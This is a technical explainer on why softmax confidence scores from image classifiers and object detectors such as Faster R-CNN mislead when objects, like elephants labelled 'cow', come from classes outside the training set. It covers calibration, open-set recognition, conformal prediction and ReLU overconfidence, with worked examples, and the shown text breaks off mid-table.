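# Softmax confidence, the closed-world assumption and unknown objects in object detection

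## How classifiers and object detectors produce a confidence score

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list. An object detector does the same for many parts of a picture. It returns rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a number between 0 and 1. This number, called the confidence, is the highest class score the model gives the box (or, for a classifier, the whole image). When an object's class is not on the list, every available label is wrong, whatever the confidence. People tend to read a confidence of 0.96 as a 96% chance that the label is right, which can be badly wrong for such objects.

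*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, by Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, opens with pictures that include elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, was trained on only the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of annotated images with a yearly competition. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reviews its history. The 20 classes include cow, horse, sheep and dog, but none of the four objects above. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, presumably for elephants, the only animals among the four. RetinaNet, a somewhat later detector with the same 20 classes, returned "cow" with 0.77.

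Detectors also mislabel unknown objects other than elephants. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), Faster R-CNN labels a goat "cow", and so does PROSER, a method meant to cope with unknown classes. The detectors in that comparison also label a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse, and a bed as a sofa. These labels are about as good as the list of classes allows, since a goat looks more like a cow than like a bus. The score of 0.96 is harder to justify, and it results from a short calculation.

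### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. With $l_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the softmax score is

$$S_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}}}$$

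Suppose a network has three classes, cow, horse and sheep, and outputs the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a picture. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 158.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 0.936 for cow, 0.047 for horse and 0.017 for sheep, which add up to 1, so the network predicts cow with a confidence of 0.936.

The exponential turns differences between logits into ratios between scores, so a modest lead in logits becomes a large lead in score. Cow's logit is 3 higher than horse's, so its score is $e^3$, or about 20, times as large. The division makes the scores sum to one, so that only the differences between logits matter. Subtracting 10 from each logit, which gives −5, −8 and −9, leaves the three scores unchanged.

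The highest of $K$ softmax scores can never be lower than $1/K$, which is the score each class gets when all the logits are equal. If the three classes are cow, horse and sheep, the least confident output possible is 0.33 for each, which still divides the whole score among known classes. As Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, softmax "by construction cannot return *none of the known classes*". A developer can add a separate rule, for example that any confidence under 0.5 means "unknown", but the rule helps only if unknown objects get low scores.

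### The closed-world assumption

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from the logic of databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used it for the rule that a system treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it from its data. For example, if an airline's database has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the system treats the flight as not connecting them. The rule presumes complete knowledge of the domain ("There are no gaps in our knowledge"), which is reasonable for an airline's own timetable.

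Computer vision researchers use the phrase in a slightly different sense. *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, by Denzler, Rodner and colleagues, applies it to a recogniser that assigns every test image to the most plausible class from the fixed set it was trained on. The recogniser treats that list of classes as complete. The consequences are arguably worse than in the database. A query for a missing flight returns "no", which is wrong only if somebody forgot to enter the flight, whereas an image from a missing class is assigned to some other class because the class scores must sum to one.

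This does no harm as long as the closed-world assumption holds, as it mostly does in ordinary benchmarks. Researchers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so both contain the same classes. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) calls these closed-set conditions. Under open-set conditions, the test also contains classes that were absent from training. The paper is aimed at robotics, and one of its test sets is SceneNet RGB-D, a large set of rendered indoor scenes with 182 different objects in its validation images. Of these objects, 100 are unknown to a network that learned its classes from COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 classes.

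"Unknown" covers two situations that matter differently for training:

- **Known classes** are those the model learns to recognise from labelled examples.
- **Known unknowns** are negatives: examples that developers include in training as things to reject.
- **Unknown unknowns** are classes that the training data do not contain in any form.

A 2018 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues used handwritten digits as the ten known classes, Latin letters as known unknowns, and characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, as unknown unknowns. A network trained only on digits gave most Devanagari characters a high softmax score for some digit. When the network was also trained on the letters, with an extra "background" output, it assigned most Devanagari characters to that output, but it still classified many as digits, some with high scores. Training on letters therefore only partly helped the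 network reject characters from another script, and nobody can collect negatives from every possible class.

These categories are harder to separate in photographs of whole scenes. In "The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection: Open Set", Dhamija and colleagues add "unknown knowns", which are objects of known classes in unfamiliar views, such as in snow or rain, that a detector may mislabel. They also add a "mixed unknown", because annotators draw boxes around the objects of interest and leave the rest of the picture unlabeled. An elephant could therefore stand at the edge of a training picture of cows, and the training procedure would treat it as background.

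### From an image to a short list of boxes

A detector first needs regions of the image to classify. In older systems, a separate algorithm proposed these regions, typically thousands per image, and this often took longer than running the neural network, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) made proposing regions a learned step inside the network. The system places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each point of a grid over the image, which gives about 20,000 candidates for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. The network adjusts the position and size of each box and gives it an objectness score, which rates whether the box holds an object of any class. Removing near-duplicates leaves around 2,000 regions, and at test time the detector can use only the 300 highest-scoring ones.

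Each surviving region then goes to a classifier. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn*, from a popular detection library, lays the procedure out plainly:

1. The network outputs one logit for each known class and one more for the background class, meaning that the region holds none of the known classes. Softmax turns them into scores.
2. The program sets the background score aside and drops every class score below a threshold.
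3. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes lower-scoring boxes that overlap it strongly. It does this separately for each class.
4. It returns the boxes with the highest remaining scores.

With its default settings, the program in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* passes at most 1,000 regions to the classifier, keeps boxes with class scores above 0.05 and returns no more than 100 boxes per image. It uses the class score to decide which boxes pass the threshold, which of two overlapping boxes to keep and which boxes to return, without checking the pixels again.

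The two scores in the elephant case, 0.96 and 0.93, add up to more than one, which is impossible for softmax scores from a single region. The "cow" and the "horse" must therefore come from two different candidate regions, each with nearly all of its total on one label. If the two boxes did overlap on one animal, suppression of the kind described above would not have removed either of them, because it only compares boxes with the same label.

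It might seem that the background class frees a detector from the closed-world assumption, since it supplies the "none of these" that a plain classifier lacks. It does so only for regions that resemble the negatives in the training images. Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects from classes that training never sampled, and the elephant is a fair illustration: Faster R-CNN had a background output available and still put at least 0.93 on a known animal, twice. (Some detectors, RetinaNet among them, have no such output and score each class independently, so their scores need not add up to one.)

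### Measuring boxes and scores

Judging whether a detector is right requires a rule for when a box counts as being on an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two 10-by-10 squares are aligned and one is then shifted sideways by 5, they share 50 units of area and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* requires a correct detection to have an IoU above 0.5 with the annotator's box, so this detection fails even though half of each square lies inside the other. A shift of 2 gives an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, which passes.

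Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a set of test images contains four cows and one elephant, and a detector returns five boxes with the label "cow":

| Rank | Confidence | What the box is on | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | elephant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | cow | 0.50 | 0.25 |
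| 3 | 0.85 | cow | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | cow | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | rock | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Three of the five boxes are correct, so precision is 0.60. The detector finds three of the four cows, so recall is 0.75. Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the box around the rock and raise precision to 0.75 without lowering recall.

Average precision (AP), which doesn't require choosing a cut, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as one moves down the ranking. The usual convention is to use, at each level of recall, the best precision at that level or any higher one. In the table, that value is 0.75 for each of the three cows found, and the missed cow counts as zero, so AP is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.56. If the elephant had scored 0.20 and come last, the full list would have had the same precision and recall, but AP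 would have been 0.75, because a false detection lowers AP more when it ranks above correct ones. Published results usually give the mean of AP over all the known classes, called mAP.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates known inputs from unknown ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, suppose three known objects score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unknown objects score 0.96 and 0.40. The known object at 0.99 scores higher than both unknown ones, while those at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than only the one at 0.40. The known object has the higher score in four of the six known-unknown pairs, so AUROC is 67%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that gave every unknown object 0.90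 and every known one 0.95 would reach 100%.

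## What a softmax score is a probability of

At best, a softmax score is the probability of a class *given that the input belongs to one of the known classes*. A confidence of 0.96 can therefore mean a 96% chance of being right only if the input does belong to one of them. Training on known classes alone gives no estimate of how likely that is.

### The two factors

Let $x$ be a picture, $k$ one of the known classes, and "known" the event that the picture's class is somewhere on the list. By the definition of conditional probability,

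$$P(k \mid x, \text{known}) = \frac{P(k \text{ and known} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)}$$

A picture of class $k$ is automatically a picture of a known class, so the numerator is simply $P(k \mid x)$. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

$$P(k \mid x) = P(k \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that this picture shows a cow, which is what a user wants. The softmax score estimates the first factor on the right. Suppose the score for "cow" is 0.94, but only 10% of the pictures like this one where the model is used show any known class. The chance of a cow is then 0.94 × 0.10, or 0.094. If 99% of them showed a known class, the chance would be 0.93, and the score would be close enough for most purposes. Because the score is at most 1, the product can never exceed the second factor.

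Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, reverse the same arithmetic to explain overconfidence. If a picture comes from outside the training classes, the probability that it belongs to a particular trained class should be low, say 0.09, and so should the probability that it belongs to any trained class, say 0.1. Dividing the first by the second gives a softmax score of 0.9. Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, likewise read the softmax output as a class probability conditional on the input being "domestic", their word for belonging to a trained class.

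### Why training estimates only the first factor

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average over the training examples of $-\ln S$, where $S$ is the score the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the network cannot tell apart a group of training pictures, of which 94% are cows and 6% are horses. If it scores "cow" at 0.94 and "horse" at 0.06, the average loss is 0.227. Scores of 0.80 and 0.20 give 0.306, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.286. The loss is lowest when the scores match the proportions in the data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the general result that the expected loss is lowest only when the scores equal the true conditional distribution of the labels.

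The training examples come from that distribution, and each has a known class. $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ is therefore 1 throughout the training data, and the loss does not depend on its value anywhere else. A farm where 1% of the animals belong to unlisted species and a farm where 90% do can yield the same training set, and hence the same network, if annotators discard the pictures of unlisted animals. As Hsu and colleagues put it, without examples from outside the training distribution there is "no principled way" to learn $P(\text{known} \mid x)$. Their classifier has a separate output that is meant to behave like this probability, but this relies on an assumption about what each part of the network will learn, which they say the design does not guarantee.

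Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a network to be unsure about something it has never seen. A network that separates cars from trucks needs only the features in which they differ, so it gives a dog a high score for "truck" if the dog happens to match trucks on those features. Networks can also be unsure about objects of known classes. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects of several classes, and networks are less sure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these pictures from pictures of unknown classes, AUROC was only around 0.6. Doubt about which known class applies lowers the score, as it should if the score is the first factor, but this doubt is weak evidence about whether any known class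 applies.

### What softmax throws away

The logits (5, 2, 1) and (−5, −8, −9) from the earlier example give the same scores because adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^a$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{l_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{l_j + a}} = \frac{e^a\, e^{l_k}}{e^a \sum_j e^{l_j}} = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If we treat a logit as the strength of the evidence for a class, the first picture looks a good deal like a cow. The second looks like none of the three animals, though slightly more like a cow than the other two. The exponentials sum to 158.5 in the first case and 0.0072 in the second, a ratio of about 22,000. Softmax divides by this sum, so the scores do not reflect whether the evidence is weak for every class.

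*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The network gave the first a confidence of 1.0 and the second 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the correct class for the second 27th. A measure of the overall level of the logits was 32.49 for the first picture and 14.08 for the second. The example shows that softmax loses information, but both pictures are of known classes, so it does not show that the lost information would identify unknown ones.

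Training doesn't make the sum of exponentials the missing second factor, the probability that the input is known. Katanyukul and Nakjai propose roughly that interpretation, matching the softmax formula term by term with the conditional probability above so that the sum over the known classes corresponds to this probability. But the match fixes only the ratio. Cross-entropy is the same for logits of (5, 2, 1) as for (−5, −8, −9), so training never ties their overall level to any frequency. The level may still be informative in practice, and energy and maximum-logit scores rely on this.

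### Calibration and temperature scaling

So far we have assumed that networks estimate the first factor well. Calibration is the test of this. If a network is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

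Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of typically 4 to 10 percentage points across a range of networks, usually from too much confidence. A ResNet with 110 layers had an error of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100. The overconfidence may arise partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly can lower the loss further just by raising its confidence.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled pictures held back from training. With $T = 2$, the logits (5, 2, 1) become (2.5, 1, 0.5) and the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

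Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers. They note that the software library scikit-learn now includes it, and trace the idea to a 1958 statistical test by Cox. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image networks are *under*confident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. It is therefore no longer safe to say that neural networks in general are overconfident about known classes in ordinary conditions.

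Calibration is harder under unfamiliar conditions. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the pictures, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of another recent network, EVA, by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 points at the highest. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changes such as new medical scanners or different populations. For single models, the most robust choice was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, though better calibration under such changes often meant worse calibration on familiar data. In all these tests the correct answer was still on the list of classes, so they don't cover the different problem that arises when an object's class is missing from the list.

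### Why calibration on known classes does not carry over

Suppose calibration on known classes is perfect. A classifier receives 1,000 known inputs with a confidence of 0.95 and is right about 950 of them. It also receives 200 unknown inputs with the same confidence and is wrong about all 200. Its accuracy at 0.95 is now 950/1,200, or 79%. In general, if a share $r$ of the inputs with confidence $s$ are unknown, then

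$$\text{accuracy at } s = s\,(1 - r)$$

This is the same factorisation, averaged over all inputs with equal confidence, where $s$ is the accuracy among known inputs and $1 - r$ is the chance that an input is known. Here $r$ is 200/1,200, or about 17%.

The share $r$ depends on how readily the network gives unknown inputs this confidence, and also on how many unknown inputs there are to begin with. Say that 10% of known inputs and 2% of unknown inputs get a confidence of 0.95. The same network then performs very differently in different places:

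| Unknown inputs per 10,000 known ones | Known inputs at 0.95 | Unknown inputs at 0.95 | $r$ | Accuracy at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 17% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 32% |

A rescaling turns 0.95 into another number, which is the same in every row. If a developer fits the rescaling on known classes, that number will be right for the first row. Mixing unknown inputs into the calibration data would instead make it right for the row whose proportions the developer chose. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

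Mattei and Loureiro show that one can compute temperature-scaled scores from the original softmax scores alone, by raising each score to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (−5, −8, −9), which have the same softmax scores, therefore remain indistinguishable at every temperature.

#### Estimating the share of unknown inputs

Data collected where the system is used can sometimes supply the missing number. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, consider a diagnostic system in use when a new disease, such as COVID-19, appears. They assume that the known diseases look the same as before, though perhaps more or less common, and that the developer has unlabelled cases from the new period.

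For example, suppose 10% of flu patients in the training data have a sign that no other disease, including the new one, produces. If 3% of all current patients have that sign, 30% of current patients have flu. The developer does the same for every other known disease, and if the shares add up to 80%, the remaining 20% of patients have something new. Garg and colleagues prove that the new class's share can be recovered if every known class has some inputs that only it produces, and they also give an alternative condition. If no region of inputs is free of the new class, no amount of data can determine its share.

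In practice, the errors in the separate estimates add up, and the method grossly underestimates the new class. Garg and colleagues instead correct for changes in how common the known classes are, then train one additional classifier to separate known inputs from new ones. They multiply each known-class score by this classifier's output, so the final system contains both factors from the equation above. It improved accuracy by 10–25% over earlier methods across seven datasets. The method needs a batch of unlabelled data in which the new class already appears, and no such batch is available when a camera records an elephant for the first time.

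### Adding a "none of these" class

The obvious response is to give the classifier one more output, for outliers, which are inputs from outside the predefined classes. The 2020 review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* calls this extension from $k$ to $k+1$ classes the simplest way to deal with outliers. The scores still add up to one, but some of the total can now go to "none of these", which seems to remove the closed-world assumption.

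The training examples for the extra output determine what it estimates. If there are none, cross-entropy is lowest when the output's score is zero for every input, so the classifier behaves as it did without the extra output. Otherwise, the output estimates the chance that a picture belongs with *those* examples, in the proportions of the training set. To estimate the chance of an unknown class in use, it needs examples that resemble the unknown objects that later turn up. The proportion of these examples must also be right, or the developer must correct for it, which again requires knowing $r$.

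Li and colleagues tested the resemblance requirement. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". They then showed it the other CIFAR-100 classes. The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. This fits the experiment with Devanagari characters described earlier, where training on Latin letters only partly helped.

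A related technique, outlier exposure, keeps the original outputs and trains the network to spread its scores evenly over them for examples from outside the known classes. In Li and colleagues' tests, this helped to detect most of the new classes but not handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the photographs used as outside examples. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of known classes.

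The extra class can still be useful. A factory camera that looks for three kinds of part, and otherwise sees only packaging, dust and the conveyor belt, can have a very good "none of these" output because a developer can photograph all of those things. The difficulty arises when the supply of objects is open-ended. Li and colleagues, whose example is autonomous driving, write that "we know there will be OOD points, but each time they are different". Object detectors have a similar output, the background class, which has its own complications.

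Another option is to drop the requirement that the scores add up to one. Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, give each class a reference point and let its score fall exponentially with the distance between that point and the network's output. An input far from every reference point gets low scores for all classes, which removes the forced choice. A developer sets how fast the scores fall, and Herta and Voigt point out that a faster fall lowers the scores. A total of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the input is known.

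### When the closed-world reading is legitimate

In many situations, $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ is close to one, so a calibrated softmax score is approximately what people take it to be, the probability that the predicted class is correct. Examples include a program that reads a digits-only form field and a machine that sorts coins after a mechanical filter has removed everything else. The list of classes only needs to cover what reaches the classifier. If at most 1% of the inputs at a given confidence are unknown, then by the formula $s(1-r)$ the resulting error in the score is less than one percentage point.

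Sometimes a user needs only the conditional probability. For example, a birdwatcher who already knows that a bird is one of three local gulls wants to know which one, and the first factor gives the probability of each.

*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) explains, with reference to a rule by Chow, that refusing low-confidence inputs is optimal in a closed world. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and passing the picture to a human has a loss of 0.2. The expected loss from accepting the top label is one minus the probability that it is correct, so the classifier minimizes expected loss by accepting when that probability is at least 0.8 and refusing otherwise. But when the input may be unknown, the softmax score is no longer that probability. With a score of 0.94 and a 10% chance that the input is known, the label has a 0.094 probability of being correct. Accepting it has an expected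 loss of 0.906, so the picture should go to the human, but a threshold of 0.8 on the score would accept it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as {cow, horse}, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, so it may seem to avoid these problems.

A developer first chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and sets aside some labelled examples, say 99. For each one, the developer computes how badly the correct label fits, for instance as one minus its softmax score. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 values. If it is 0.7, the set of labels predicted for a new picture contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.3. The value for the new picture's correct label is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 values, so the set contains the correct label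 at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all inputs and isn't guaranteed for any particular kind of picture.

The argument assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the new picture could have come anywhere in the sequence of examples without changing the probabilities. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, point out that existing classification methods also implicitly assume that every label has already occurred. The sets these methods produce can contain only labels seen before, so they always miss a new label. Xie and colleagues prove that coverage can fall below the target by as much as the probability of a new label. If the target is 90% and 5% of inputs have new labels, coverage can be as low as 85%. If 20% have new labels, coverage cannot be higher than 80%. Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that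 sets built from softmax scores can also be misleadingly small for unfamiliar inputs. For example, the set for a picture of an elephant may well contain only "cow".

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a "joker" to the set when the label may be new. Their test for this builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next label is new as roughly the share of examples whose label has occurred exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 labelled pictures are the only ones of their species, about 5% of future pictures should show a species not yet seen. This method suits a naturalist who labels whatever turns up, but not a detector whose developers chose 20 classes in advance and collected many examples of each. No class there has only one example, so the estimated chance of a new label is zero, and elephants that appear later violate the assumption of exchangeability.

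## Why networks give high scores to classes they have never seen

Given an unknown object such as an elephant, softmax could spread the total score evenly over the known classes, but networks often put nearly all of it on one class. There are two main explanations. In extrapolation, confidence keeps rising as inputs get further from the training data. In overlap, the network represents the unknown object with nearly the same internal numbers as a known one, so the last layer gives both similar scores.

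### Regions without an outer edge

Suppose a classifier uses an animal's height and ear length to separate cows from horses with a straight line. Each class gets half of an infinite plane, so the classifier labels even an animal with three-metre ears as a cow or a horse. With more classes or measurements, the regions take other shapes, but together they still fill the whole space.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues built a formal theory on this observation in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They used support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap between two groups of training examples. In their illustration, a plane separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon lies on the dogs' side, far from any dog, and the classifier labels it "dog" because there is no second boundary beyond the dogs.

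The region classified as cow remains unbounded even when a high softmax score is required. If the logits for cow and horse are linear in the two measurements, the score for cow exceeds 0.9 wherever the cow logit is more than about 2.2 above the horse logit. This region is everything on one side of a straight line parallel to the boundary between the classes. The threshold therefore excludes only a strip along that boundary, and scores are higher everywhere beyond the strip.

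Scheirer and colleagues call the danger *open-space risk*. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier accepts an input as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the part of the accepted region that is far from the training examples, and $S_o$ a large ball containing both $O$ and the examples of that class. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

which is the share of the accepted space that lies far from any known example. Suppose the training dogs lie between 2 and 4 on a single measurement, the classifier accepts everything above 1, and "far" means more than 1 outside the dogs' range. If the ball reaches from −10 to 10, the accepted stretch has length 9. The part above 5 is open space, so the risk is 5/9, or 0.56. If the ball reaches from −100 to 100, the risk is 95/99, or 0.96. A second boundary at 5 would bring it down to zero.

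Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimizing open-space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Both terms matter because a classifier that accepted only tiny regions around the training dogs would have little open-space risk but would miss most new dogs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) notes that thresholding softmax scores does not satisfy this formal definition. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier adds a second plane parallel to the first, which reduces the half-space to a slab that is still unbounded in directions parallel to the planes.

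When there are several classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) combines the open space accepted for each. A softmax classifier with no rejection rule accepts everything, so its risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. The measure's weakness is that it counts volume, and most of the volume in the space of possible images is static that no camera will ever record. Photographs of elephants take up almost none of it. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as just one possible definition of the risk.

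### Confidence far from the training data

Neural networks can draw curved boundaries, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, do not close off their class regions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits follow one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per class.

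The theorem's condition is that $V$ does not contain two identical rows in any region. Then for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

In other words, if one multiplies an input by a large enough number, the confidence comes as close to 1 as one likes. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The proof is short:

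1. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ wins once $\alpha$ is large. Because the rows differ, ties occur only in a negligible set of directions.
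3. The winner's lead over every other class grows without limit, so the other exponentials shrink to nothing beside its own.

For example, let the logits in the last region be $2\alpha + 1$ for cow and $1.5\alpha + 4$ for horse. At $\alpha = 6$ both logits are 13 and each class scores 0.5. At $\alpha = 10$ the cow logit is higher by 2 and cow scores 0.88, and at $\alpha = 20$ it is higher by 7 and cow scores 0.999. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the difference, so cow still reaches 0.999, but at $\alpha = 34$. Adding a background class doesn't remove the problem either, because it only adds another row to $V$, and "background" then has the highest logit along some rays and "cow" along others.

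Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Every term shrinks toward zero as the input $x$ moves away from $x_l$, so far from the data all logits approach zero and each of the $K$ classes scores about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also prove how far away the input must be for every score to fall within a given margin of $1/K$. For example, with ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every score lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is more than 2.2 away from every training example.

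The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images. To test how far an input must be scaled, they started from random noise and increased $\alpha$ until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce this kind of overconfidence, but these images are strange, since a factor of 28.1 turns about 96% of the pixels in uniform noise completely white.

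#### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Their first method, CEDA, resembles outlier exposure but uses noise images as the outside examples, and these make up half of each training batch. The second, ACET, first alters each noise image within a set limit to make the network as confident as possible, and then penalizes that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100.

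| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET works very well on noise and fairly well on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes. It does nothing for CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like CIFAR-10's but show other classes. This is the row that most resembles an elephant among cows, and it suggests that extrapolation into empty space is not what makes such pictures score high. (Even ACET networks still reach 99.9% confidence if one scales the input far enough, as the theorem requires.)

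### Feature length and angle

In the same row, the unknown photographs average 0.764 with ordinary training and the known ones 0.949, although the theorem might suggest that unfamiliar inputs would score higher. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that softmax confidence separates known from unknown datasets with an AUROC of 75% to 99% in published tests, well above chance. They argue that trained networks have two built-in tendencies that lower the score on unfamiliar images.

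Both concern the last layer. It receives a list of numbers called the feature vector, $z$, and holds a weight vector $w_i$ for each class. Leaving out the small constant terms, the logit is the product $w_i \cdot z$, which equals the length of $w_i$ times the length of $z$ times the cosine of the angle $\theta_i$ between them. The softmax score is therefore

$$S_i = \frac{\exp(\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lVert w_j \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_j)}$$

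The length of $z$ multiplies every logit, so shortening it has the same effect as raising the temperature. The angle shows how well the pattern of features fits each class. Suppose there are three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

| Length of $z$ | Direction of $z$ | Logits (cow, horse, sheep) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | straight at cow | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 |
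| 1 | straight at cow | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.691 |
| 4 | halfway between cow and horse | 2, 2, −4 | 0.499 |
| 8 | 30 degrees from cow, towards horse | 6.9, 0, −6.9 | 0.999 |

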